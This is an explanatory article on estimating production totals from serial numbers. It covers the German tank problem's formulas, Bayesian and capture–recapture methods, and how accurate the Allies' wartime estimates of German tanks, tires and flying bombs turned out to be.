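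In a second paper, in 1954, Goodman tried the method on office furniture. He listed the serial numbers on 31 pieces, including desks and bookcases, in the Division of Social Sciences at the University of Chicago. The lowest was 83 and the highest 2,787. The blog post *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis* reproduces the numbers and the calculation, which gives an estimate of about 2,883 with the formula for an unknown first number. Höhle and Held add that Goodman's secretary, Mrs. Denny, found the university's records, which showed a true total of 2,885.

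Goodman was lucky to come so close. With 31 items and a total of 2,885, the formula for an unknown first number has a standard deviation of about 129, so he could easily have been off by 100. If the university's numbers started at 1, the formula for a series that starts at 1 was more precise, with a standard deviation of about 90, although its estimate of about 2,876 was slightly further from the true total.

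### Bayesian answers

A general might want the probability that the enemy has more than 100 tanks, which Bayesian statistics gives and the formulas above do not. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible total before anyone has seen a serial number. It then multiplies each probability by the chance of drawing the observed sample if that total were correct. The results, rescaled to add up to 1, are the new probabilities, called the posterior.

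People had thought about the problem in this form before the tank work became known. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) notes that Harold Jeffreys had already treated it in Bayesian terms as the tramcar problem, in which the numbers are on a town's trams. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) reports that in 1942 Alan Turing and Andrew Gleason sat in a crowded restaurant in Washington and discussed a version with taxi license numbers.

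The simplest choice is a flat prior, which makes all totals equally probable. For the four tanks, Höhle and Held's formulas then give

P(N is greater than n) = (59 × 58 × 57) / (n(n − 1)(n − 2))

for any n of 60 or more. This probability is just over one half at n = 74 and just under at n = 75, so the median is about 74.5, close to the unbiased estimate. The general's answer is about 20 percent.

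The posterior mean is (k − 1)(m − 1)/(k − 2), or 88.5. It is well above the median because N cannot be lower than 60 but could be far higher, and a few very large totals pull the mean up. The most probable value is 60, since the observed sample is more likely when the total is smaller. But 60 is almost certainly too low, so the median is the better summary.

With only two captured tanks, the mean is infinite. The posterior probability of a total n is (m − 1)/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying this by n gives (m − 1)/(n − 1), and the mean is the sum of these terms over all possible n. The terms shrink like 1/59, 1/60, 1/61 and so on, and the sum of such a series grows without limit. With one tank, the probabilities themselves shrink this way, so they cannot be rescaled to add up to 1, and a flat prior without a ceiling gives no posterior.

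The trouble comes from the prior, which gives a total of a billion tanks the same probability as a total of a hundred. Any realistic ceiling on the total makes the mean finite, but the ceiling then largely determines the mean. Suppose the two tanks are numbers 42 and 60. The mean is about 178 with a ceiling of 1,000 tanks and about 575 with a ceiling of a million, while the median rises only from 112 to 118.

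A prior proportional to 1/N gives less weight to large totals, and it works even for a single observation. Someone who uses it after seeing one tram, number 100, would give roughly even odds that the town has more than 200 trams. For the four tanks, this prior lowers the median to about 70 and the 95 percent limit to about 124, from 159 under the flat prior. The new limit is almost the same as the upper end of the exact interval in the previous method.

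The choice of prior matters most when the sample is small. Simon works an example with three tanks, numbered 3, 14 and 15, from a true total of 20. With a flat prior up to a ceiling of 35, the posterior median is 19, and totals from 15 to 25 hold at least 80 percent of the probability. Raising the ceiling to 70 moves the median only to 20 but extends the top of the range to 29. With the original ceiling and nine more tanks, the range narrows to 19 and 20.

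Höhle and Held show that the prior matters little when the sample is large. The Munster Bank in Ireland collapsed in 1885, and an economic historian later wanted to know how many customers each branch had. For the head office in Cork, the only surviving evidence was a list of 48 depositors with unclaimed money, whose account numbers ran from 63 to 1,812. The unbiased estimate of the total is about 1,849, and the posterior mean under a flat prior is about 1,850. Höhle and Held then imagined that a former employee had put the number at around 2,000. A prior built around that figure moved the posterior mean by less than two accounts.

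None of these calculations can show whether the bank kept issuing new numbers while older customers closed their accounts. If it did, 1,849 is an estimate of the accounts ever opened and is too high for the number of customers at the time of the collapse.

### Where the assumptions fail

A larger sample cannot correct an error in the assumptions. It usually makes matters worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong figure.

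**Unused numbers.** The formula estimates the last serial number the factory reached, which equals the number of tanks only if the factory used every number. If it used 60 percent of them, the analyst has to multiply the estimate by 0.6, as the EWD in effect did for the partly filled blocks of 100 in the tank series. The analyst has to get that percentage from other evidence, because k and m would be the same whether or not the factory skipped numbers.

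If two factories each number their tanks from 1 to 1,000 and an analyst pools the captured numbers, the estimate will be near 1,000 instead of 2,000. Finding two tanks with the same number would reveal the mistake. *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement* (2022) describes the wartime problem as making a separate estimate for each block of numbers. This avoids the mistake but leaves fewer tanks for each estimate. The standard deviation of the estimated total is about 5 percent with twenty tanks from one series, but about 9 percent with four tanks from each of five equally long series.

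A sample of captured tanks leaves out the newest ones because troops cannot capture tanks that have not reached the front. If the factory makes 100 tanks a month and they take three months to arrive, the estimate will miss about 300 tanks, however many the troops capture. An analyst who knows the delivery time can add them back.

Other kinds of skew are harder to correct. Simon suggests that older tanks might have gone to fronts that opened early in the war, where they could have been harder to capture. The sample would then favor newer tanks. If the series starts at 1, the resulting error is limited, because m can never exceed N and the estimate can therefore be too high by at most about N/k, or 5 percent for 20 tanks. A sample that favors old tanks can give an estimate that is much too low, because its highest number may be far below N. When the first number is unknown, a sample bunched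 at either end of the series has too small a spread and gives too low a total.

Goodman proposed a check for skew that compares the sample with numbers spread evenly between the sample's lowest and highest values. For every point in that range, it calculates the share of each set that falls at or below the point, then finds the largest difference between the two shares. For the furniture, that difference was 0.16. More than 31 percent of random samples would differ by at least that much, so Goodman had no reason to reject the assumption that the sample was random.

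Goodman's check can easily miss a serious problem. The blog post *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis* simulated 100 samples of 31 from a series of 2,885, drawn from a bell curve centered on 500 so that high numbers were rare. The estimates averaged about 1,534, little more than half the true total, and the highest was 2,266. The check rejected only 33 of the 100 samples at the strict threshold Goodman gave as an example. The post concludes that either the check or the threshold is poorly suited to the job. The check may miss such samples partly because it uses the highest number in the sample as the top of the range, so a sample with no high numbers can look like a good sample from a shorter series.

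**Units captured together.** Suppose the four tanks had been numbers 57, 58, 59 and 60, all from one delivery. The formula would still give 74, because k is still 4 and m is still 60. But capturing one tank from that delivery would have been nearly as informative as capturing all four. An analyst who counts the delivery as a single observation gets an estimate of about 119 instead of 74, and an upper limit of 1,200 instead of 125. France has the same difficulty with slow sensors. They can detect one wisp of odor several times, so k overstates the number of separate observations and the interval is too narrow. One of his remedies is to count separate encounters with the odor instead of individual readings, which for tanks would mean counting deliveries.

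### What repeat sightings can show when the numbers are random

If a factory gives its products random ten-digit numbers, the highest number in a sample reflects the length of the numbers rather than the factory's output. Each number still identifies one unit, so an observer can recognize a unit that turns up twice. Such repeats become rarer as the population grows.

Ecologists use this to count animals, a method known as capture–recapture. Suppose observers record 100 different trucks in the spring. In the autumn they record 80 trucks from the same fleet, and 8 of these were on the spring list. Since the spring list contains about a tenth of the autumn trucks, it probably contains about a tenth of the fleet, which would then have about 1,000 trucks:

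100 × 80 / 8 = 1,000

The uncertainty depends mainly on the number of repeats, which was 8. It could easily have been 5 or 11 by chance, giving an estimate of 1,600 or about 730. *Sequential Sampling Tagging for Population Size Problems* (Goodman, 1953) studied ways to estimate the size of a population by drawing samples and tagging what they contain.

An observer with one continuous list of sightings can estimate the total from the repeats. Suppose 60 sightings are of 50 different trucks, 40 seen once and 10 seen twice. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a way to estimate the chance that the next sighting will be of a new truck, which Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed and used in wartime code breaking. The estimate is the share of sightings that were of trucks seen only once, which here is 40 of 60, so the chance is about two-thirds. The chance of seeing a known truck is therefore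 about one-third, which means the 50 known trucks are about a third of the fleet and the total is about 150.

If there has been only one repeat, the estimate is T(T − 1)/2, where T is the number of sightings up to and including the repeat. A first repeat on the 25th sighting would suggest about 300 trucks.

The number of sightings needed to get a repeat grows with the square root of the population. In a fleet of a million vehicles, an observer would typically need over a thousand sightings. If the vehicles were numbered consecutively, seeing 20 of them would be enough to estimate the total to within about 5 percent.

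Counting repeats also works only if a unit can turn up twice. A captured tank will not be captured again, but the same tank could appear in two sets of captured documents, such as a headquarters list and a repair depot's records, and an analyst could treat these as the spring and autumn lists. The two sets would have to be independent. Tanks that broke down often might be overrepresented in both, which would produce too many repeats and make the estimated total too low.

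Chatterjee and colleagues show that consecutive and random numbering are two ends of a range. For each item in a sample, they ask whether the other items alone would prove that it exists. With consecutive numbers, finding tank 60 proves that all the lower-numbered tanks exist. Three of the four tanks in the original example pass this test, which suggests that the 60 tanks known to exist are about three-quarters of the total. This gives an estimate of 80 instead of 74. For samples of four, the method is about 7 percent too high on average, but the excess is negligible once the sample reaches 20. With random numbers, an item proves only its own existence, so it passes the test only if it appears more than once in the sample, and the estimate for the trucks is again 150.

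Some labels fall between the two. A file's location on a computer proves that every folder above it exists, but doesn't show what else those folders contain. Suppose a random sample of 100 files and folders proves that 300 exist, counting the folders above them. Suppose also that for 50 of the 100, the locations of the other 99 would have been enough to prove they exist. The 300 are then about half of everything on the computer, so the estimate is 600. This method works without numbered files or repeats in the sample.

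## Estimating tanks and flying bombs from the numbers on their parts

The formula for serial numbers works best on a single unbroken series, but the chassis numbers of German tanks fell into separate bands with many unused numbers. After its first tank report, the EWD examined captured tanks more closely and found better series on their parts.

### Gearboxes

Ruggles and Brodie write that the gearboxes for each type of tank had only one or two series of numbers, with no gaps. This helped with the Panther, which three firms were building in November 1944, each with its own band of chassis numbers. According to *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)*, MAN ended the month at 121273, Daimler-Benz at 124988 and MNH at 128855. Analysts could use the chassis number of a new MAN tank to update their estimate for MAN but not for the other two firms, whereas its gearbox number belonged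 to one of at most two series for all Panthers.

To get from gearboxes to tanks, the analysts subtracted the gearboxes used as replacements. A complete calculation would also subtract those still in stock:

tanks assembled = gearboxes made − gearboxes used as spares − gearboxes in stock

If the stock stays the same size, it has no effect on the estimate of monthly output.

Ruggles and Brodie claim that the gearbox markings of one fairly new tank could update the estimate as well as a large sample of chassis numbers from new tanks. A tank that left the factory a few weeks ago must be near the end of the series, so its gearbox number is close to the total. The formula's standard deviation of 58 percent for a single tank doesn't apply here, because it is for a tank that could come from anywhere in the series.

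Two tanks with known assembly dates give a rate of production. Suppose a tank assembled in September has gearbox number 5,200 and one assembled in November has number 5,860. The gearbox factory made about 660 gearboxes in two months, or 330 a month. If a tenth were spares, the rest were enough for about 300 new tanks a month.

This method is more reliable for the running total than for one month, because assemblers did not necessarily install gearboxes in numerical order. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* (2016), an online compilation based on books by the tank historian Thomas Jentz and others, puts Panther production at about 5,260 by the end of November 1944, including 318 in that month. A gearbox 150 places out of order would change the estimated total by 3 percent but could change the estimate for the month by almost half. Ruggles and Brodie write that the EWD knew the November figure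 by January 1945, but they do not print it, so one cannot compare it with the 318.

Tank guns, radiators, turret motors and wheels provided more series of numbers. A gun had as many as six numbered components, so the analysts could work with quite small samples. Comparing several parts from one tank helps to catch a misread number or an unusual replacement. But those parts are less informative than the same parts from several tanks, since the factory installed all of one tank's parts at about the same time.

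### Dated parts and pipeline time

A tank's chassis showed only the year of assembly, and late in the war some tanks did not show even that. But many parts carried the month and year of their inspection. Ruggles and Brodie give the example of a tank captured at the front in December 1944 whose parts had dates from June to October. The factory could not have finished the tank before the last part was ready, and it needed time to reach the front, so November was the most likely month of assembly.

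The reasoning fails if a repair shop has replaced a part. A replacement gearbox made in October would make a tank built in July look three months too new. An analyst can guard against this by comparing the dates on all the parts, because a single late date among many early ones probably belongs to a replacement.

The same dates gave the pipeline time. In the example, the oldest part was made about five months before the tank was assembled, and the tank reached the front within about another month. People choosing bombing targets needed both figures, because a factory with five months of parts in stock or on the way could keep running that long after bombers hit its supplier.

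The raids on the German ball-bearing industry at Schweinfurt cut bearing production heavily, but the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947) found that they did not cause even a temporary setback in aircraft production. The aircraft and engine plants had full stock bins and more bearings on the way. Designers also eliminated bearings from some equipment, and the plants that had escaped the bombing increased their output.

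The EWD also used pipeline time to settle whether Germany as a whole was short of ammunition. At one stage of the war, ground intelligence reports and prisoners suggested that the German army was running short. If the shortage was nationwide, the ammunition industry might be a good target, because the army would be firing shells almost as soon as the factories made them. Each piece of ammunition carried its exact assembly date, so the EWD could check the ages of captured stocks from different fronts.

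If a hypothetical army fires two million shells a month and its shells are typically four months old when fired, about eight million shells are in depots or on the way. Bombing every shell factory would have little effect on the guns for about four months.

The EWD found that the pipeline was more than adequate for all but a few types of ammunition, and the planners rejected the industry as a target. Transport problems in particular areas later turned out to have caused the shortages. Estimates from captured dumps may have overstated the pipeline somewhat, since ammunition left in a dump is probably older than what the guns were firing. But if the trouble was in transport, one would expect old shells in the depots and shortages at some guns.

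### Panther output from the wheels of two tanks

Before the Normandy landings, the EWD estimated Panther production from only two tanks by studying the rubber tires on their wheels.

Manufacturers cut a number into the inside of each tire mold, and the number came out raised on every tire the mold produced. They usually numbered the molds for each size of tire from 1, without gaps. In its earlier work on truck and aircraft tires, the EWD had used these numbers to estimate how many molds each firm had. To convert that estimate into the firm's capacity, it asked British manufacturers how many tires a mold could make in a day.

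The Russians had captured one of the Panthers and given it to the British, and British and American troops had captured the other. The EWD dated the first tank's assembly to March 1943 and the second's to February 1944. According to Ruggles and Brodie, each tank had 48 wheels, six on each of its eight axles.

All 48 tires on the 1943 tank came from one plant. Their mold numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each number appeared between three and eight times. Ruggles and Brodie conclude that the plant had only nine molds. If the plant had used a tenth mold as much as the others, the chance that none of the 48 tires came from that mold would have been 0.9^48, or about 0.6 percent.

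Three companies had made the tires on the 1944 tank. One of them had supplied about 20, with a highest mold number of 77. The formula gives

77 + 77/20 − 1 = 79.85

or about 80 molds. Ruggles and Brodie do the same calculation by adding an average gap of about 3 to the highest number.

They also estimate the error. The plant had at least 77 molds if it had used all the numbers, so 80 could be at most 4 percent too high. They put the chance that 80 was less than 10 percent too low at 13 in 14. One can check this by supposing the plant had 88 molds. The chance that all 20 tires would come from the first 77 is then (77/88)²⁰, or about 1 in 14.

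Twenty tires from one tank could well have serial numbers that are close together, like those of 20 tanks from one delivery. Their mold numbers should be more varied, because a plant runs its molds side by side, and even one day's output can include tires from all of them. Ruggles and Brodie point out that molds running at full capacity produce tires at about the same rate, so each mold has about the same chance of appearing in the sample.

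The EWD estimated the molds at the other two companies in the same way. It then calculated tank production by two methods:

- British wheel manufacturers estimated how many wheels the molds could supply. The analysts set aside a percentage for replacements and assumed that the rest went to new tanks.
- For the Mark III, Mark IV and Mark VI, the EWD already had production estimates from serial numbers. It counted the wheel molds for each type and worked out how many molds went with a given output of tanks, then applied the relationship to the Panther.

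Both methods gave a production rate of about 270 tanks a month by February 1944, if the factories were assembling tanks as fast as the molds could supply wheels. Each tank had 48 wheels, so that rate required 12,960 wheels a month.

Ruggles and Brodie do not print the total number of molds, the output per mold or the percentage of tires set aside for replacements, but invented figures show how much the estimate depended on them. If 200 molds each make three tires a day for 26 days, they produce 15,600. Setting aside a sixth for replacements leaves 13,000, enough for about 271 tanks, while setting aside a quarter leaves enough for only about 244. The comparison with other tanks helped check such guesses, but both methods used the same count of Panther molds, so neither could reveal an error in that count.

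### How well the Panther estimate holds up

Ruggles and Brodie report that actual production in February 1944 was 276. The later compilations give a lower figure:

| Panthers in February 1944 | Number |
|---|---|
| EWD estimate | 270 |
| Production, according to Ruggles and Brodie | 276 |
| Production, according to later compilations | 266 |
| Accepted by the army | 256 |
| Issued to troops | 238 |

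The 266 consists of 106 from MAN, 70 from Daimler-Benz and 90 from MNH. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* and *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)* agree on it, though they may rely on the same books. The estimate is close to either production figure. Output was steady that winter, averaging about 270 a month from December to March, so a one-month error in the EWD's dating of the tank would not matter much.

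A larger error in the date would matter. Ruggles and Brodie say that the 1944 tank was captured in Sicily, but the fighting there ended in August 1943, six months before they think the tank was assembled. They probably had the place wrong, and the tank may have come from the Italian mainland, where the Allies were still fighting in 1944. If it did come from Sicily, its wheels showed the capacity of mid-1943. German factories built only 132 Panthers that June and 190 in July, so the match with February 1944 would have been a coincidence.

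The date of the other tank is also uncertain. According to *German Tank Monthly Acceptances*, the factories rebuilt all but three of the Panthers they had made from January to April 1943, and the army counted the rebuilt tanks among those it accepted in May. A tank assembled in March had therefore almost certainly gone back to the factory before it reached the front. If the factory changed its wheels, the nine molds show the plant's capacity a month or two later than the EWD thought. This has little effect on the estimate of 270, which depended on the 1944 tank.

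Some later accounts give the Panther 32 wheels instead of 48. If the EWD used 48 and the right number was 32, the same supply of wheels would have been enough for 405 tanks a month. Details in Ruggles and Brodie's article favor 48 for the 1943 tank, at least as the number of tires the analysts examined. With 32 tires and nine molds, the reported range of three to eight tires per mold would be possible only if one mold had made eight tires and the other eight molds had made three each.

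None of these problems shows that the estimate was wrong, and it gave the Allies good reason to expect many more Panthers in Normandy than they had planned for. But the agreement to within a few percent was partly luck, because the British figures for output per mold and the allowance for replacements could easily have introduced a larger error, even with a perfect count of the molds.

### Flying bombs without enough sheet metal

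Germany fired its first V-1s at London on the night of 12–13 June 1944. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* records that only four of the eleven launched that night hit the city, and that the main attack began three nights later.

The system for numbering the finished bombs was too complicated for the EWD to work out from the wreckage it had, so it used the numbers on major parts, such as the air grids and fuel controls. The results from different parts agreed and showed production rising sharply.

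The EWD estimated that Germany had made 13,000 bombs before the first launch. Ruggles and Brodie put the true figure at about 12,000, based on documents and interviews. The EWD estimated that Germany made another 18,000 in June and July.

Far fewer bombs were arriving. *Sustained Flyingbomb Campaign* (1944), in the New Zealand newspaper *Dominion*, reported a British official estimate that 5,250 were fired from the middle of June to the end of July. If the EWD was right, Germany was building more than three bombs for each one it launched. The analysts knew their figures did not fit the launch rate but found no satisfactory explanation during the war.

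They later learned that the parts makers had been producing as many parts as the serial numbers indicated, but the assembly plants did not have enough sheet metal to turn them into bombs. According to Ruggles and Brodie, Germany had planned to reach 6,000 bombs a month but probably never completed more than 3,000 in a month. Output for June and July was therefore probably no more than 6,000, a third of the estimate.

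The sheet metal may not explain the whole error. The estimate of 18,000 in two months works out to 9,000 a month, well above even the planned peak. Some parts may have been spares, or the parts makers may have been working ahead of the assembly plants.

Parts from bombs that had been fired could reveal how many unused parts were in stock, probably because the assembly plants did not always use the oldest parts first. If they had, the highest number in the wreckage would have risen only as fast as the plants used up parts, but the estimates followed the production of parts. The plants may have taken parts from the stock in no particular order, or used the newest first, so that new high numbers kept appearing while thousands of lower-numbered parts stayed on the shelves.

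The error can't be measured precisely because nobody has a reliable total for V-1 production. The Speer Ministry records contradict even partial reports from the assembly plants. The web page *German V-Weapon* lists 2,000 bombs for June and 3,000 for July, which fits Ruggles and Brodie's limit, but its compiler warns that the monthly figures are unsourced. The figures exceed 3,000 in September and October, and they add up to only 4,676 from February to May, far below the 12,000 that Ruggles and Brodie accept for the period before the first launch. Bombs built for testing before February might account for much of that difference, since the page cites a book that puts the number of V-1s used in tests at 6,000 to 8,000.

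The markings also showed that about 50 firms were making V-1 parts, a finding the overestimate did not affect. The EWD concluded that the industry was too dispersed to be a good target. V-2 rockets were easier to count because several parts of each one carried the finished rocket's number.

A count of parts, less spares, gives an upper limit on the number of finished products. It equals the actual number only if every other part is arriving fast enough and the stock of unused parts is not growing. The Panther estimate also assumed this, and in February 1944 the assumption was roughly true.

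Checking more parts does not help if their makers all follow the same production plan. The air grids and fuel controls gave consistent figures, but neither was evidence about the supply of sheet metal. The launch rate was better evidence because only finished bombs could be launched. If the dates on parts in newly captured equipment show that the parts are older each month, unused parts are probably piling up, although this sign will be missing if assemblers use the newest parts first.

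## How accurate the estimates were, and why they beat conventional intelligence

After the war, Ruggles and Brodie checked the EWD's estimates against the records of the German armaments ministry, which Albert Speer headed from 1942. Most of the estimates they report were within about 20 percent of the recorded output. The conventional estimates they give were two and a half to eight times too high.

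### The estimates beside the German records

In this table, the figures for tanks and tires are monthly, and the rest are totals for the period. The last column gives the conventional estimate where Ruggles and Brodie report one.

| Product and period | EWD estimate | German records | Error | Conventional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks, June 1940 | 169 | 122 | +39% | 1,000 |
| Tanks, June 1941 | 244 | 271 | −10% | 1,550 |
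| Tanks, August 1942 | 327 | 342 | −4% | 1,550 |
| Truck and car tires, early 1943 | 147,000 | 159,700 | −8% | |
| Aircraft tires, early 1943 | 28,500 | 26,400 | +8% | |
| All tires, early 1943 | 175,500 | 186,100 | −6% | 900,000 to 1,200,000 |
| Light trucks, 1942 | 16,500 | 14,436 | +14% | |
| Medium trucks, 1942 | 62,300 | about 53,430 | +17% | |
| Heavy trucks, 1942 | 18,500 | about 11,960 | +55% | |
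| All trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | 79,827 | +22% | 200,000 |
| Half-tracks, 1941–44 | 48,900 | 52,691 | −7% | |
| 7.5 cm Pak 40 (anti-tank gun), 1942 | 2,200 | 2,112 | +4% | |
| 7.5 cm KwK 40 (tank gun), 1944 | 3,300 | 3,360 | −2% | |
| 7.5 cm KwK 42 (tank gun), 1944 | 3,350 | 4,210 | −20% | |
| V-2s, to 15 September 1944 | 670 (minimum) | 1,900 | −65% | |
| V-2s, 15 September to 29 October 1944 | 1,030 | 900 | +14% | |
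| V-2s, 29 October to 24 November 1944 | 700 | 600 | +17% | |
| V-2s, 24 November 1944 to 16 January 1945 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 | |
| V-2s, 16 January to 15 February 1945 | 700 | 700 | 0 | |

The recorded tire figures are averages for the whole of 1943, but Ruggles and Brodie say production was steady all year. The estimates for individual plants tended to be slightly too high, probably because some makers numbered motorcycle tires in the same series as other tires. Ruggles and Brodie do not explain how the plant estimates could be too high when the estimated total was too low.

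Trucks were the only product in the table that the EWD overestimated in every category. Ruggles and Brodie put the error for heavy trucks at about 36 percent, but the difference between their two figures is 55 percent of the recorded output. They may have mistakenly divided by the estimate instead of the recorded output. The real errors may also have been smaller, because Ruggles and Brodie suspect that the ministry counted only trucks for direct military use. They suspect this because the EWD's estimates for individual plants almost never exceeded the plants' own records.

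For half-tracks, the estimates were 6 or 7 percent low in 1941 and 1942, almost exact in 1943 and 15 percent low in 1944. The report came out in March 1945, when the Allies had probably captured few of the vehicles built in the last months of 1944, so one would expect the 1944 estimate to be low.

The KwK 42 was the Panther's gun. According to *German Tank Monthly Acceptances*, the army accepted 3,777 Panthers in 1944, so an estimate of 3,350 guns would have left more than 400 tanks without one, unless the factories had started the year with a large stock. Comparing the numbers of guns and tanks could have exposed this error.

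The EWD also estimated each firm's share of each product's output, which mattered to people choosing bombing targets. For the Panther in 1944, it estimated that MAN made 40 percent, Daimler-Benz 29 percent and MNH 28 percent. The recorded shares were 35, 31 and 31 percent.

The tank figures are harder to judge because Ruggles and Brodie do not say which tanks the figures cover. For the same three months, *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists 81, 186 and 323 tanks, compared with 122, 271 and 342 in the ministry's records. The compilation omits command tanks and the Panzer 38(t), a Czech design that Germany took over, which probably explains most of the difference. If the EWD also left out the Czech tanks, its estimates for 1940 and 1941 were less accurate than they appear. The 1941 estimate of 244 would be well above the true figure instead of 10 percent below it.

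### Where 246 and 245 come from

Popular accounts usually give a much more impressive result. Statistical Consultants Ltd reports that the formula put German production from June 1940 to September 1942 at 246 tanks a month, compared with 245 in German records and 1,400 estimated by conventional intelligence. War History Online says the statisticians were wrong by only one tank.

Ruggles and Brodie do not print any of these three numbers, but their figures for June 1940, June 1941 and August 1942 have almost the same averages:

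- EWD estimates: (169 + 244 + 327) / 3 = 246.7
- German records: (122 + 271 + 342) / 3 = 245
- Conventional estimates: (1,000 + 1,550 + 1,550) / 3 = 1,367

The EWD's estimate was 47 tanks too high in the first month, 27 too low in the second and 15 too low in the third. These errors nearly cancel, so the average over the three months was less than two tanks a month too high. The individual monthly estimates were off by about 30 tanks on average, or 12 percent of average output. That is still a good result for wartime intelligence, but much less accurate than being off by one tank.

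Errors tend to cancel out in totals that cover long periods, which can make estimates look more accurate than they are. Ruggles and Brodie's main chart therefore compares their estimates with German records separately for each type or model and each year.

Someone apparently averaged the figures for the three months and described the result as the average for the whole period between them. Statistical Consultants Ltd prints the averages just above a table of specific months. The commonly quoted period also ends in September 1942, a month after the last figure in Ruggles and Brodie's table.

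The three months were fairly typical. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists an average of 197 tanks a month for them and 203 a month for all 28 months from June 1940 to September 1942. The second figure is probably too low, since the compilation shows only 13 Panzer IIIs for the last five months of 1940 and seems to be missing some. The true average for the period was therefore probably somewhat above 245.

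It is not clear who first published the averages. Now I Know's *Tanks for the Info* credits the Guardian with the story about serial numbers, but gives the estimate as 255. *How the Allies Used Germany's Serial Numbers Against Them*, another version by the same writer, Lewis, gives 255 for the estimate and 256 for the German records. This looks like a copying error in which a 4 became a 5 and the two numbers were swapped. The underlying monthly figures go back to Ruggles and Brodie's 1947 article.

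The averages also hide an error in the growth rate. German records show that monthly tank production grew by a factor of 2.8 between June 1940 and August 1942, but the serial-number estimates implied a factor of only 1.9, mainly because the estimate for 1940 was much too high. One possible reason is that a tank's chassis showed only its year of assembly, so the analysts had little direct evidence about a particular month. The serial numbers therefore gave a less accurate estimate of how fast production was growing than of its level in 1942.

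### Assault guns and test rockets

The EWD's worst estimates for armored vehicles were for assault guns, which were built on a tank chassis with the gun in the hull instead of a turret. Its estimates were 18 percent too low for 1940 and 1941, 71 percent too low for 1942 and 62 percent too low for 1943.

Ruggles and Brodie do not give the numbers of vehicles, but *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* allows a rough calculation. It lists about 790 assault guns for 1942 and 3,250 for 1943, including those armed with howitzers. If the ministry's figures were similar, the EWD estimated about 230 for 1942 and 1,230 for 1943, and so missed some 2,000 assault guns in 1943. The army accepted about 5,700 tanks of the types in the compilation that year.

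The field teams had neglected assault guns. One collector was known as "Panther-happy", and the teams kept giving tanks priority to the end. For many types of assault gun, the EWD had no serial numbers. The formula gives no estimate without at least one captured vehicle, so the missing types seem to have added nothing to the total.

The EWD could have corrected the mistake because it was also estimating the production of the guns themselves. The two sets of estimates contradicted each other, and the analysts knew that the one based on vehicles was doubtful. Ruggles and Brodie write that the gun figures reflected the true level of production, but they do not explain why the EWD did not adopt them.

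The first V-2 estimate was too low for a similar reason. Germany had used up many early rockets in tests and numbered them separately from the rockets it later fired at England and Belgium. The EWD could not tell from fragments of the later rockets how many test rockets there had been. It estimated that Germany had produced at least 670 rockets by 15 September 1944, but the actual number was about 1,900.

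The EWD had correctly described 670 as a minimum. The 1,230 rockets it left out were mostly ones that Germany could no longer fire, so the error mattered more for estimating the factory's capacity than for estimating the threat to London. The rocket that fell in Sweden was experimental, so the EWD had presumably already handled a rocket from the series it missed.

Ruggles and Brodie call the V-2 estimates "completely reliable". This is fair for the four later periods combined, for which the EWD estimated 3,530 rockets and the actual number was 3,300. Two of the estimates matched the actual figures exactly, but those figures are all round hundreds, so the matches show only that the estimates were right to within about 50 rockets. The matches were also partly luck. The first analysis used seven rockets, which gives the formula a standard deviation of about 12 percent, and the largest used 25,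 which gives about 4 percent. The standard deviation is larger for the output of a short period.

More than 90 percent of the estimates in Ruggles and Brodie's chart were accurate enough to be useful, and all those with large errors were too low. Collecting too few markings tends to produce underestimates, because the analyst misses whole series. But the chart leaves out the V-1, which had no reliable official figures. The EWD overestimated V-1 production about threefold in June and July 1944. The estimate for heavy trucks was also well above the recorded figure.

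### How the conventional estimates went wrong

When the first tank report appeared, Allied intelligence believed that Germany had built about 40,000 tanks in all, including about 18,000 in 1942. The serial numbers showed that the total was no more than 14,000 and gave an estimate of 3,400 for 1942.

Ruggles and Brodie first blame the inaccuracy of conventional estimates on the methods used. Analysts usually estimated a national total by projecting prewar output forward or by working back from the size of the army. Both methods required them to assume several quantities they could not observe, and they could narrow the range of possible answers only by making rigid or unrealistic assumptions.

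Errors in such assumptions multiply. Suppose an analyst starts with the correct prewar output and makes four adjustments, for factories converted to military work, new factories, longer hours and faster methods. If each adjustment is 50 percent too high, none of them looks absurd, but the final estimate is about five times too high:

1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 5.1

The conventional tank estimates for 1941 and 1942 were off by about this much. Ruggles and Brodie do not show how the agencies reached those figures, so the example is only one possible explanation for the error.

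The size of the German army should have provided a check on the conventional estimate of 1,550 tanks a month. Lewis says that the Axis used about 1,200 tanks in the whole Battle of Stalingrad, fewer than Germany was supposed to be making each month. But an analyst who believed the estimate could assume that the rest were in reserve, in training schools or already destroyed in Russia.

Collecting more reports from agents and prisoners did not narrow the range of estimates, because an analyst could find a report to support almost any rate of output for a given plant. After Germany's quick victories in Poland and France, very high figures seemed reasonable. Ruggles and Brodie write that Nazi propaganda had turned those victories into a myth of German invincibility and that Allied intelligence was still under its influence.

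They present no direct evidence that this belief caused the overestimates. It is a plausible explanation for tanks, which had been prominent in both campaigns, but a less obvious one for tires, which the agencies overestimated by about as much. Analysts may have overestimated tire production because they projected prewar output forward and missed the lasting drop when the factories converted to military tires.

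The Allies greatly overestimated German tank production in 1942, but by early 1944, before the Normandy landings, they were underestimating the number of Panthers, an important German tank. Belief in German strength also cannot explain this underestimate. In both cases, the Allies had very little evidence that could have corrected a wrong impression.

### Why the markings did better

The markings came from the manufacturers' own record-keeping, and they limited how much an analyst's expectations could influence his estimate. If a firm's tanks had chassis numbers from 1 to about 500, he might wonder whether the firm had built 300 or 500, but he could not reasonably conclude that it had built 5,000.

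The EWD still had to make assumptions, such as how many numbers in each block of 100 the tank producers had used. If an average block held 60 tanks and the analysts assumed 70, their estimate would be 17 percent too high. Even if they assumed every block was full, the estimate would be only two-thirds too high, as long as they had identified the bands correctly. They could also test many of their assumptions against the markings, as they did by measuring the gaps between Continental's monthly groups of tires.

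Analysts could check estimates from different parts of the same tank against each other. If the estimate from chassis numbers was wrong, there was no particular reason to expect the same error in the estimate from engine numbers, which came from other firms. But two agents' reports about a factory might both repeat the same rumor.

The contradictory estimates for assault guns show that a cross-check is useful only if somebody acts on it. Agreement between checks doesn't guarantee a good estimate either, as the V-1 case showed.

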